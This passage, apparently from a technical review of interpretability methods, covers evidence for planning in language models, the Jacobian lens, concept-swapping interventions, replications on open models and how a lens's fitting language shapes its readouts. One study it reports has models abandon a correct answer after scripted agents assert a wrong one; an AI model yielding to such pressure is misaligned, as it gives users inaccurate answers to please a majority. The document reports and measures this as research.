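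Next, they fitted linear maps that predict tokens up to five places further ahead, much as in Future Lens, and checked which features the maps relied on. At every distance, the maps' reliance on a feature correlated negatively with its *Q*, so they relied more on features that mainly affect the next token. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation, because if later words were decodable because the model stores them for later, the maps should have relied most on features with a high *Q*. Decoding a later word is therefore poor evidence that the model has planned it.

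The result doesn't rule out planning. A map fitted to general text mostly reflects what is common there, so it could miss plans that occur only in special cases such as poems. A planned word that changes the very next token would also have a low *Q*, because its effect is immediate. Detecting that kind of plan requires an intervention.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" in English is a convenient test, because it depends on a word the model hasn't written yet. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) first looked for a direction in the token embeddings that separates words starting with a vowel sound from the rest. They fitted it on words like "apple" and "banana", where spelling and sound agree, and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". The direction correctly classified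 129 of 132 exceptions across three models.

They then applied a version of Future Lens to the state just before the article. In late layers, the word after the article was among the top five decoded tokens about 90% of the time, far more often than in a control with random positions. They also mapped the vowel direction back to this state. Moving the state along that direction reversed the choice of article in up to 84–90% of cases, depending on the model.

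These reversals could have a simpler cause. In late layers, the state already favours one article, "a" or "an", and "an" almost always precedes a vowel sound. The fitted map could therefore get the vowel part of its forecast from the article. If so, the direction mapped back would be partly an article direction, and would change the article without changing any forecast.

Hanna and Ameisen avoid this problem by starting from the planned word. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and used transcoders, networks that replace the MLP layers and split their computation into sparse features, to find features for "accountant" that were active at "is". Setting these planned-word features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" in cases they had previously gotten right, and multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely in cases they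 had gotten wrong. The interventions barely affected "a", presumably because it is the default.

Much of the "accountant" feature's influence on "an" must pass through features that select the article, rather than acting on the score of "an" directly. When the researchers froze all the other features, the interventions had much less effect. This is planning by their definition, though only one word ahead. Performance improved with model size. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a", while the 14B model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

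### Rhymes

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used rhyming poems to test for planning over a longer distance. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and its next line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the line end in "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In a sample of 25 poems, injecting a different planned word at the line break made the line end in that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

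*What's the plan?* (2026) tests whether the earlier words in a line prepare for its rhyme. It takes a line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removes its last word and the preceding lines of the poem, and has the model fill in the missing word. If the model still picks a word with the right rhyme, the rest of the line must lead towards that rhyme.

Smaller open models show much less planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) counted a feature as evidence of planning if it decoded to a later word, and if suppressing it removed that word and changed both the next token and a token in between. Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met these conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step. The same model did seem to plan in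 some programming tasks. The researchers could classify 24 of 60 tasks that it solved, and 13 of the 24 involved planning.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on 985 opening lines. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they showed little sign of choosing the earlier words in the line to lead to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes and found that information about the rhyme is concentrated at the last word of the first line and at the line break, though it appears at the line break only in larger models.

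Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested whether models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters use the hidden state at the line break to choose the next line's rhyme. When Jacopin injected a rhyme word there, the models wrote it as the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end didn't change. Jacopin then replaced the line break's entire state, at every layer, with the state from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

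However, the original rhyme word was still in the text, and the models could still attend to it at the end of the line. The experiment therefore shows that these models don't depend on a plan stored at the line break, but they may still prepare the rhyme elsewhere. Jacopin does not think the result refutes the work on Claude, a far larger model. That work used a private model and private transcoders, and nobody outside Anthropic has reproduced it from start to finish.

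## The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats every layer as if it already used the output's coordinates, and the tuned lens learns a correction from the model's final predictions. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, calculates the correction from the model itself by measuring how a small change to a state would alter what the model writes, either now or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

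### The average Jacobian

A small change to one entry of the residual-stream vector at layer ℓ and position *t* passes through the later layers at that position, and attention also carries it to later positions. The number in row *i* and column *j* of the Jacobian matrix is how much entry *i* of a final-layer state changes per unit of change in entry *j* of the layer-ℓ vector.

Each prompt has a separate Jacobian for every pair of positions *t* and *t*′, where *t*′ is either *t* itself or a later position. Gurnee and colleagues average them all into one matrix per layer:

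*J*_ℓ = average over prompts, *t* and *t*′ ≥ *t* of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

They multiply the state by this matrix before the usual output step:

J-lens at layer ℓ = *W*_U Norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ)

The Jacobian lens averages over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to pretraining data. Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5. For that model, the lens uses the derivative of the second-to-last layer's state, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

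If *J*_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the logit lens. The blog post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* checked this in code and found no difference between the two lenses' outputs.

As an example, suppose the state at "Davis" in "Miles Davis plays the" is (1, 2) and the toy model's three token rows are unchanged. Suppose also that the average comes from two other prompts, A and B. In each of these prompts, a state affects the final state at its own position and at one later position.

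| Prompt | Jacobian for the same position | Jacobian for the later position |
|---|---|---|
| A | rows (1, 0) and (2, 1) | rows (0, 4) and (0, 0) |
| B | rows (1, 0) and (−2, 1) | rows (0, 4) and (0, 0) |

The average of the four matrices has the rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and it turns the state (1, 2) into (4.5, 1). Ignoring normalisation, the two lenses give these readings:

| Token | Logit lens score | Probability | J-lens score | Probability |
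|---|---|---|---|---|
| trumpet | 1 | 0.21 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| horn | 2 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.03 |
| thing | 1 | 0.21 | −3.5 | under 0.01 |

The J-lens favours "trumpet" because the second entry of the state strongly raises "trumpet" at a later position. If we averaged only the two same-position matrices, we would get the identity, which would make the J-lens the same as the logit lens. In this example, the lenses differ only because the J-lens includes effects on later tokens.

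### What averaging keeps

In the example, the first entry of the state pushes towards "horn" in prompt A and away from it in prompt B, so the two effects cancel when averaged. Averaging is meant to cancel such prompt-specific effects, which a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes with the model's general tendency to say a word. An instruction like "today is opposite day" changes how the model uses almost every concept that follows.

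Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive. For a direction *v* of length 1, they show that

length of *Jv* = *a*(*v*) × ρ_τ(*v*) × ρ_c(*v*)

The first factor, *a*, is the average size of the effect of a nudge along *v* on the final states. The other two, ρ_τ and ρ_c, lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ is high if the effect points the same way at different later positions, and ρ_c is high if it does so in different contexts.

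In the toy example, nudging the first entry has an average effect of 1.12, but only 0.5 remains because the effect differs between prompts (ρ_c = 0.45). Nudging the second entry has an average effect of 2.5, of which 2.06 remains. The lens therefore gives more weight to information that matters in the same way for many tokens, such as the topic of a document, than to information that changes from word to word, such as the part of speech.

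Ostrow and colleagues confirmed on four open models that the leading J-lens directions score higher than random directions on all three factors. They also trained a two-layer transformer on a hidden Markov model made of three independent parts. When the parts differed only in how long they tended to keep their state, the lens ranked them in the predicted order.

The J-lens found directions for the three parts without using the ideal beliefs, which most of the belief-state experiments needed. However, Ostrow and colleagues designed this source to vary one factor at a time, and the results were noisier when a token's meaning depended on the token before it.

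The average of many Jacobians may not behave like any one of them. In the open models, the average Jacobian differed visibly from those of individual prompts. A J-lens readout describes what a state would tend to make the model say across many contexts, which may differ from what the state does in the current one.

### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Sonnet 4.5, using a two-step question whose answer was the colour of Mars. They number the model's layers from 0 to 100, by percentage of depth. With the J-lens, the top word went from "color" to "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards.

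Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) explains the difference by comparing derivatives with regression. A map fitted to the model's outputs captures what usually follows from a state, including conclusions that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative describes the effect of a very small change to the state, which is too small to trigger those later steps.

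For example, let *m* be how strongly a state represents "Mars". Suppose a later layer writes "red" with strength 0 if *m* is below 0.4 and strength 1 if *m* is above 0.6, with a steep rise in between. If *m* is always close to 0 or 1 in real text, a small change in *m* never changes "red", so the derivative is zero. But a line fitted to the data has a slope of 1, because "red" always accompanies "Mars", so the fitted map outputs "red" before the later layer has computed it.

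The example also shows a drawback of derivatives. "Mars" really does cause "red" here, and the derivative misses it.

Nanda's explanation depends on how the states are distributed. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) applies Stein's lemma, a theorem that the average derivative equals the slope of the best-fitting linear map if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. If a model's states were Gaussian, and each final state depended only on the earlier state at the same position, averaging derivatives would give the same matrix as least-squares regression. Neither condition holds in a transformer, because its states contain extreme outliers, as Ostrow and colleagues point out, and its final states also depend on other positions. The tuned lens also differs in its objective, which is to match output probabilities rather than the final state.

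To compare the lenses more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known intermediate word that was neither in the prompt nor the predicted next token. They counted how often each lens ranked this word highly at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and word associations, and larger for the other four sets, which included translation and arithmetic.

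The tuned lens came last, and found almost nothing in the association and poetry prompts. Those two sets are a particularly hard test for it, since the next token at the point of measurement was a full stop or a line break. The tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the model's output, and the J-lens was the worst through most of the network. The tuned lens is therefore still the better choice for a researcher who wants to know what the model will output next.

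In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, though, the tuned lens hardly used the state. Its matrix was close to the identity, and nearly all of its difference from the logit lens came from the offset, which is the same for every input. This fits the less interesting explanation for the common words that Gupta and colleagues found in Pythia's early layers.

### Why later tokens matter

Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens to its use of later tokens. In Anthropic's tests, versions that considered only the token at the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. (These tests may understate how much such versions help in earlier layers, because they give credit for finding a word at any layer, and the logit lens works well in late ones.)

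Nanda's example is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model retrieves information about him, including "basketball" and "Chicago". Neither is likely to be the next word, but both may help predict later words. A lens that measures the effect on later outputs can pick up "basketball" at "Jordan", while a lens that decodes only the next token is less likely to.

Future Lens is used to find this kind of stored information too, but the J-lens does not need a separate map for each distance. Its readout doesn't show when a word might appear, so "basketball" at the top could refer to the next token or to one a hundred tokens later.

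The difference is clearest when the model has to work on one thing while writing another. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 copy a sentence about a painting and told it to work out 3² − 2 at the same time. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", and finally "edly", the rest of the word. The model wrote only the copied sentence. In related tests, however, mentioning a concept in the prompt made it appear in the readout almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it.

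### J-lens vectors and the J-space

The final normalisation divides all the scores by the same number, which doesn't change their order, so tokens are ranked by the dot product of the state with one fixed vector per token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives these vectors with the normalisation's learned gain included. Without the gain, they are the rows of *W*_U *J*_ℓ, which Gurnee and colleagues call J-lens vectors. In the toy example, the vector for "trumpet" is (0.5, 2), and its dot product with the state (1, 2) is 4.5.

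A model has more tokens than dimensions, so its J-lens vectors usually span the whole residual stream. Because almost any state is some combination of these vectors, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of states that can be built by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25. For any other state, they find the closest such combination and call it the state's J-space component.

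The limit of 25 was chosen by adding vectors until the next one improved the match no more than a random direction would. The median number of vectors added before reaching that point was about 25 in the middle layers and close to zero in the first third of the network. Even in the middle layers, the selected vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in the states after subtracting what random directions explained.

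These directions can be important even though they account for a small share of the variance. The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the output, and Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected this way can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance.

Twenty-five vectors can also represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words appeared among the top 25 tokens across the middle layers, and only one or two at any single layer. When the list contained only animals, nearly all 80 appeared by the time the model had read the first few, including those it had not yet read.

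Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a global workspace, an idea from neuroscience in which many specialised processes share information through a small common store. They present this as an analogy, and the evidence for the J-space does not depend on it. They also note that a transformer lacks the feedback loops that the brain is thought to use to share information in this way.

### Swapping one concept for another

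To test whether the model uses J-lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues exchange one concept for another during a run. They first calculate how much of each concept's vector a state contains. If it has 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", they change it to 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". In general,

new state = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*)

where the two columns of *V* are the J-lens vectors, *c* holds the two amounts, and σ exchanges them. The rest of the state stays the same.

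In the first experiment, the model had to choose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Replacing "soccer" with "rugby" made it answer "rugby". Across 14 categories, the swapped-in word reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials, though it had always ranked outside the top ten before the swap.

This result is not very surprising, because J-lens vectors are by definition the directions that make the model more likely to say a word. A better test starts from a concept vector found without the J-lens. The researchers recorded the model's state just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about soccer", and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into its J-space component, which contained only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder.

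They scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps. Swapping the J-space component brought the new word into the top five in 59% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 5%. They then swapped the remainder again while clamping the relevant J-lens amounts, which means holding them at their original values throughout the run so that later layers can't write the new concept back into the J-space. With clamping, the remainder's success rate fell from 5% to zero.

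That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In the final layers, a word's J-lens vector is nearly the same as its row of the unembedding matrix, so clamping it in those layers also nearly fixes the word's score. The model could then hardly name the new word, whatever route the information took.

Two-step questions avoid this problem, because the swapped concept is not the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without naming it. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed the top answer to the one that fits the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

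Gurnee and colleagues then repeated the splitting experiment on 90 two-step questions. This time they found each middle concept by averaging states from other prompts that implied it. The J-space component accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | New word among the top five when naming an item | Answer changed to match in two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
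| J-space component of a concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens amounts clamped | 0% | 6% |

The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that most of the remainder's influence also passes through the J-space, because the clamp leaves the answer free to change. But the 28% shows that a J-lens readout covers only part of what represents the concept.

Some of these swaps could have a simpler explanation. The vector for "France" might already contain part of "Paris", or both might share a general French direction that the model combines with "capital city". Changing "France" to "China" would then push the answer towards "Beijing" without any second lookup. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model uses the middle step to find the answer.

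An arithmetic example gives stronger evidence that a swap doesn't just push the model toward a particular answer. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The effect of 63 depended on which step's value it replaced. A separate test on Opus 4.5 edited each intermediate value using average differences between states instead of J-lens vectors. The edits worked at the same depths where the lens had first shown each value.

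They also found evidence of planning. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 ended its next line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "the morning light". The edit also changed the word before the rhyme, which is the kind of backward effect that Hanna and Ameisen require.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes how swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. It argues that the four answers must come from one shared representation, because editing one of several separate copies would change at most one answer. But swaps worked best for countries. The full experiment used 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and the swaps changed the top answer in 76 of 192 trials,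 including 42 of 48 for countries and none for numbers. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the total to 101.

Swaps along logit-lens and tuned-lens directions changed answers less often than swaps along J-lens directions. On two-step questions, removing a J-lens direction altered the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. This result suggests that the older lenses are only less effective for interventions, though Barez and colleagues say they are largely unsuitable.

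### When the model doesn't use the decoded word

A word can also appear in the J-lens without affecting the model's current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and swapped the name of the language in the J-space. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", the model identified the passage as French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when continuing the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

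The name of the language appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, so the readouts alone couldn't have shown which answers depended on it. The model seems to use other information in the state to write in the right language.

The same division appeared when the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were almost unaffected. The J-space seems to matter more for combining information in new ways than for routine text prediction, although the researchers can't yet predict which tasks will need it.

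### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They averaged Jacobians over 25 prompts and built new test questions suited to the model's abilities. Nanda concludes that the core claims hold, but the individual results were mixed.

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Translation | Replicated for both reading and swapping |
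| Recognising misspelled words | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but related words ranked highly |
| Naming an item after a swap | Weak positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Two-step questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the middle step |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

The result for two-step questions matters most, because it does not rule out the simpler explanation for this model. Nanda suspects the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that are already closely related in the model. He also thinks the failures on poetry and arithmetic could come from mistakes in the replication or from Qwen being less capable. For now, the replication is stronger evidence that the J-lens can read concepts than that models use those concepts as steps in their reasoning.

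Nanda also expects false positives. Averaging derivatives over ordinary text is a crude way to find a concept's direction. An inaccurate direction probably does more harm in an intervention than in a readout, because removing a slightly wrong vector leaves part of the concept in place and may disturb something else. He recommends using the lens to find possible explanations for a model's behaviour and then testing them by other means.

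### Missing words and unreadable layers

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can't directly represent a concept that takes several tokens. For example, "blackmail" appears only as "black". Even when every concept has its own token, the readout is only a list, so it can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related.

A model's vocabulary therefore affects what researchers can find. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and Nanda's group found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" often appeared on ambiguous sentences, such as puns and crossword clues. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun, though removing them had little effect. Nanda calls the finding preliminary. A model with a mostly English vocabulary might represent the same thing but have no token that could reveal it.

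Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around the limit with a "template lens". They collected passages that stopped just before a chosen word, averaged the model's states at that point, and compared this average with the averages for other words. This gave them vectors for words of any length. Swapping the vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first piece of each name didn't. But the template lens is closer to a regression than to a derivative, and like the tuned lens it sometimes jumped ahead to the answer.

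The J-lens also gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Information there may not yet be in a form the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian may be a poor guide so far from the output. One experiment suggests that the model does change at about this depth. The researchers fed Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names. In early layers, the state changed gradually as they adjusted the blend, but from about layer 38 it switched sharply from one country to the other. The switch was visible without the J-lens, but it doesn't show that earlier layers contain nothing readable.

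Finally, the J-lens relies on a first-order approximation. Derivatives describe small changes, but the lens applies them to whole states. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) distinguishes changes that keep a state on the curved surface where the model's states normally lie from changes that move it off that surface. The average Jacobian includes both, so it partly reflects how the model would respond to states it may never produce. The swaps are large changes, so the derivative doesn't guarantee that they will work. Their success is therefore separate evidence that the directions matter.

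## When a decoded word is evidence about the computation

Suppose a lens decodes "Spain" from the middle layers of a model that is completing "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". The model may be working out the answer by way of Spain, but the word could also appear for other reasons, and each explanation needs its own test.

| What a decoded "Spain" may show | How to test it |
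|---|---|
| The lens tends to produce the word anyway | Refit the lens on other text, and apply it to states that have nothing to do with Spain |
| The state contains information about Spain | Check that "Spain" outranks a comparable word, such as "Norway", when the text implies Spain without naming it |
| The information is already in the output's coordinates | Check that the plain logit lens finds the word too |
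| Later layers use the information | Replace "Spain" with "Norway" in the state and see whether the answer changes from Madrid to Oslo |

A word can pass some of these tests and fail others. It can also matter for one task but not another, as Gurnee and colleagues found when they swapped the names of languages.

### A word that nobody said

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) ran versions of most of these tests. A model first completed a statement like the one about the Sagrada Familia. Three scripted agents then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model had to answer again. Nobody mentioned Spain during the exchange.

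Ni and Zou decoded the state where the second answer began, and counted how often the unspoken middle step ranked among the top 100 tokens. They subtracted the same figure for a control word, the middle step of an unrelated question. To test for use, they also added the J-lens direction of the middle step to the state and checked whether the model went back to its original answer. These are the results for cases where the model had given in to the majority:

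| Model | J-lens score | Logit lens score | Returned to the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 | 41% (control word: 8%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 | 19% (control word: 9%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 | at most 4%, as with the control word |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | below 0.01 | 0% |

The J-lens scores show that the information was present in at least three of the models. Ni and Zou also hid the model's earlier answer, "Madrid", from which it might have recovered Spain. The J-lens scores were then between 0.25 and 0.43 in all four models, so the models can work out the middle step from the question alone.

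The low logit-lens scores suggest that the information was not yet in the output's coordinates, but this depends on the cut-off at rank 100. When Ni and Zou compared ranks without a cut-off, the logit lens also placed the middle step above the control word. In this comparison, the J-lens had no advantage over the logit lens in Qwen3.6-27B and did slightly worse in Gemma.

The evidence that the model uses the decoded word is weaker. Adding the direction worked only in the two Qwen models, and Ni and Zou chose the best strength after seeing the results. Adding "Spain" also shows only that the model can still get from Spain to Madrid, not that it was using Spain when it said Rome. The swaps on two-step questions are a better test of use, because they change a middle step in a computation the model is carrying out.

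Ni and Zou also found that a lens can miss certainly relevant information. They had first tried to read the letter of the model's preferred answer to multiple-choice questions. As a check, they told the model which letter to report regardless of its own answer. In 1,000 cases, the lens never ranked the letter of the model's own answer first. The absence of a word is therefore poor evidence that the information is absent, unless the same lens has detected a known case at the same layer and position.

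### One state, two languages

A lens also depends on the text used to fit it. Ni and Zou refitted the J-lens for Qwen3.5-4B on dialogue, on Wikipedia text and on a mixture, and their scores changed by only about 0.02. Changing the language of the text has a much larger effect.

*Sparse Readout Prism* fitted Jacobian lenses on either 100 English or 100 Chinese web texts and applied them to the same hidden states from 80 prompts. On Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens for 64% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language disagreed on only 1% to 10%.

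On Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51% to 80% of the prompts, and fitting each on 300 texts made little difference. Lenses fitted on English and German disagreed on 27% to 87%. Even when fitted on the same English texts, a Jacobian lens and a regression-based lens disagreed on about half of the prompts or more.

One of the prompts stated in Chinese that the capital of China is Beijing, then asked for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave "伦敦" (London). On 39 of the 80 prompts, the English lens gave mostly Latin script across the layers and the Chinese lens gave mostly Chinese script, though this happened less often with lenses fitted on 300 texts.

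This is a problem for claims that a model "thinks in English". Gurnee and colleagues decoded English words from a model's intermediate computation on a Chinese prompt and concluded that the computation was in English. They may be right, but the language of the decoded words can't establish this if a lens fitted on Chinese text would have produced Chinese words.

This is probably because the J-lens averages over the fitting texts. If those texts are in English, a state that represents London will mostly make the model more likely to write "London". The lens then includes the later layers' choice of language, even if the state doesn't favour any language.

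### Splitting tokens into shared features

In the London example, the lenses decode different words that seem to refer to the same city. The method in *Sparse Readout Prism* can test whether they do by splitting each token's row of the unembedding matrix into features it shares with other tokens.

This simplified example uses invented numbers. Suppose the matrix has one feature for the city, one for English words and one for Chinese words. The token columns show how much of each feature each token's row of the matrix contains, and the lens columns show how strongly the decoded state points along each feature.

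| Feature | "London" | "伦敦" | State from the English lens | State from the Chinese lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| English words | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Chinese words | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A token's score is the sum of the products. With the English lens, "London" scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1.5 = 7.5 and "伦敦" scores 6.5. The Chinese lens reverses the scores. The two lenses give different top words, but the city feature contributes 6 points to the top word in each case.

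To find real features, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the matrix instead of on activations. It approximates each row as the average row plus a combination of at most a few hundred feature directions. If *h* is the state that the lens passes to the output step, the score of a token is exactly

score = *h* · average row + Σ (amount of feature *i* in the token's row) × (*h* · direction of feature *i*) + *h* · remainder

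The average row cancels when we compare two tokens' scores. In a sentence about a programmer, Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". The features contributed 20.43 to this difference and the remainder contributed −0.06. The largest contributions came from features related to software defects.

The current version of *Sparse Readout Prism* uses the model's weights and also trains the autoencoder to preserve the top token's score on states from English text. (The abstract of an earlier version described the method as using only the weights.) The features still don't depend on which texts the researchers used to fit the lenses, so they give both lenses a common basis for comparison.

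The researchers tested the features on 8,009 score differences between pairs of tokens, across six models. They counted a reconstruction as successful if it scored the right token higher and was off by less than half the true difference. The method succeeded on 72% to 81% of the differences, depending on the model, 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points more than the best of six simpler methods. Reconstruction can preserve individual scores better than whole predictions. When the researchers replaced the entire unembedding matrix of Gemma-4-E2B with its reconstruction, the top token stayed the same only 33% of the time.

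The features also help identify the intended meaning of ambiguous words. Using eight features per meaning, the researchers did this for 20 words in Qwen3.5-2B with 90% accuracy. Shuffling the training labels reduced accuracy to 41%, and a simple probe on the whole state reached 96%.

The current version reports that the English and Chinese lenses shared a dominant feature on 75% of prompts (60 of 80) at layer 26 of Qwen. The dominant feature is the one that contributes most to the top token's score. A comment by one of the researchers on the earlier version had given a figure of 77 out of 80. The 75% includes prompts where both lenses chose the same word, which makes a shared feature unsurprising. Where the words differed, the dominant feature was the same in 44% of cases on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral.

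The lenses agree more when the comparison includes all the features. The contributions to their top scores had an average cosine similarity of about 0.70, compared with less than 0.10 for pairs of different concepts from the same type of task. The lenses seem to pick up much of the same content, though the language used to fit them affects more than the choice between translations.

### Singular vectors of the same matrix

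A simpler way to analyse the unembedding matrix is singular value decomposition, which writes it as

*W*_U = *U S V*ᵀ

Each column of *V* is a direction in the space of states, and the matching column of *U* gives every token a score along that direction. The matching singular value in *S* measures how strongly moving along the direction changes the logits. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) listed the highest-scoring tokens for the first 30 directions in three models, which takes five lines of code and no input text.

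In GPT-OSS-120B, the first direction favoured punctuation and common function words. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several directions favoured Korean characters. In Gemma-2-2B, the first direction favoured old English spellings such as "Monfieur", where the "f" stands for the long s that printers used before the nineteenth century. Miyashita concludes that Gemma's training data contained a large amount of old printed text, but does not test this. Rare tokens can also end up with similar rows because training mostly pushes their scores down together, so a tight cluster doesn't necessarily mean the data contained many such words.

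Miyashita also looked only at the highest-scoring tokens for each singular vector. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the lowest-scoring tokens are just as informative.

These directions describe the output step, not what the model is computing on a particular prompt, but they may help identify words that come from the lens itself. Gemma's first singular value is nearly four times its second, so a lens could rank the tokens at one end of the first direction highly even when the state it decodes is meaningless.

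### Common words and the failed replication on GPT-2

Token frequency can also make a lens look better than it is. The learned offset in GPT-2's final normalisation gives each token a fixed score, whatever the state contains. A blogger who tried to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2 found that these scores correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. A lens can therefore rank the correct token fairly highly just because the token is common.

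The replication compared how highly the two lenses ranked the model's own next-token prediction on 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small. On GPT-2 medium, the blogger counted the J-lens as doing better at one of 23 layers, but its median rank there was 221 and the logit lens's was 220, which is at best a tie. At the earliest layer of GPT-2 small, subtracting the fixed scores worsened the logit lens's median rank from 43 to 910, which means that much of its apparent success there came from frequency. The same subtraction worsened the J-lens's median rank from 2,759 to 40,992 out of about 50,000, worse than random ordering.

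When the blogger kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the average Jacobian, the J-lens did beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its ranks had improved because it kept predicting common tokens. Across all 60 prompts, it gave only nine different top tokens, all of them commas, spaces and similar filler.

The failure on next-token predictions counts less against the J-lens because it was usually the worst lens at predicting Claude's output too, and because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. However, the J-lens also did worse at predicting each of the five tokens after the next one, where its use of later positions should have helped. The fit was also sensitive to small choices. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers about twentyfold, but it still did worse.

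The successes on Claude and Qwen came from testing whether a lens could find an unspoken intermediate word. The replication didn't include this test, so it doesn't contradict those results, but it does show that the J-lens isn't better than the logit lens for every model and purpose. Model size can't fully explain the difference, because Ni and Zou found a clear advantage for the J-lens in the middle layers of Qwen3.5-4B but not in Gemma-4-E4B, where both lenses found the word only near the output.

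### From one model to another

The logit lens has its own problems with carrying results between models. DoLa, a method for making models more truthful, assumes that facts emerge gradually through the layers. It uses the logit lens to get probabilities from an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability rises most between that layer and the last:

DoLa score = log(final probability ÷ earlier probability)

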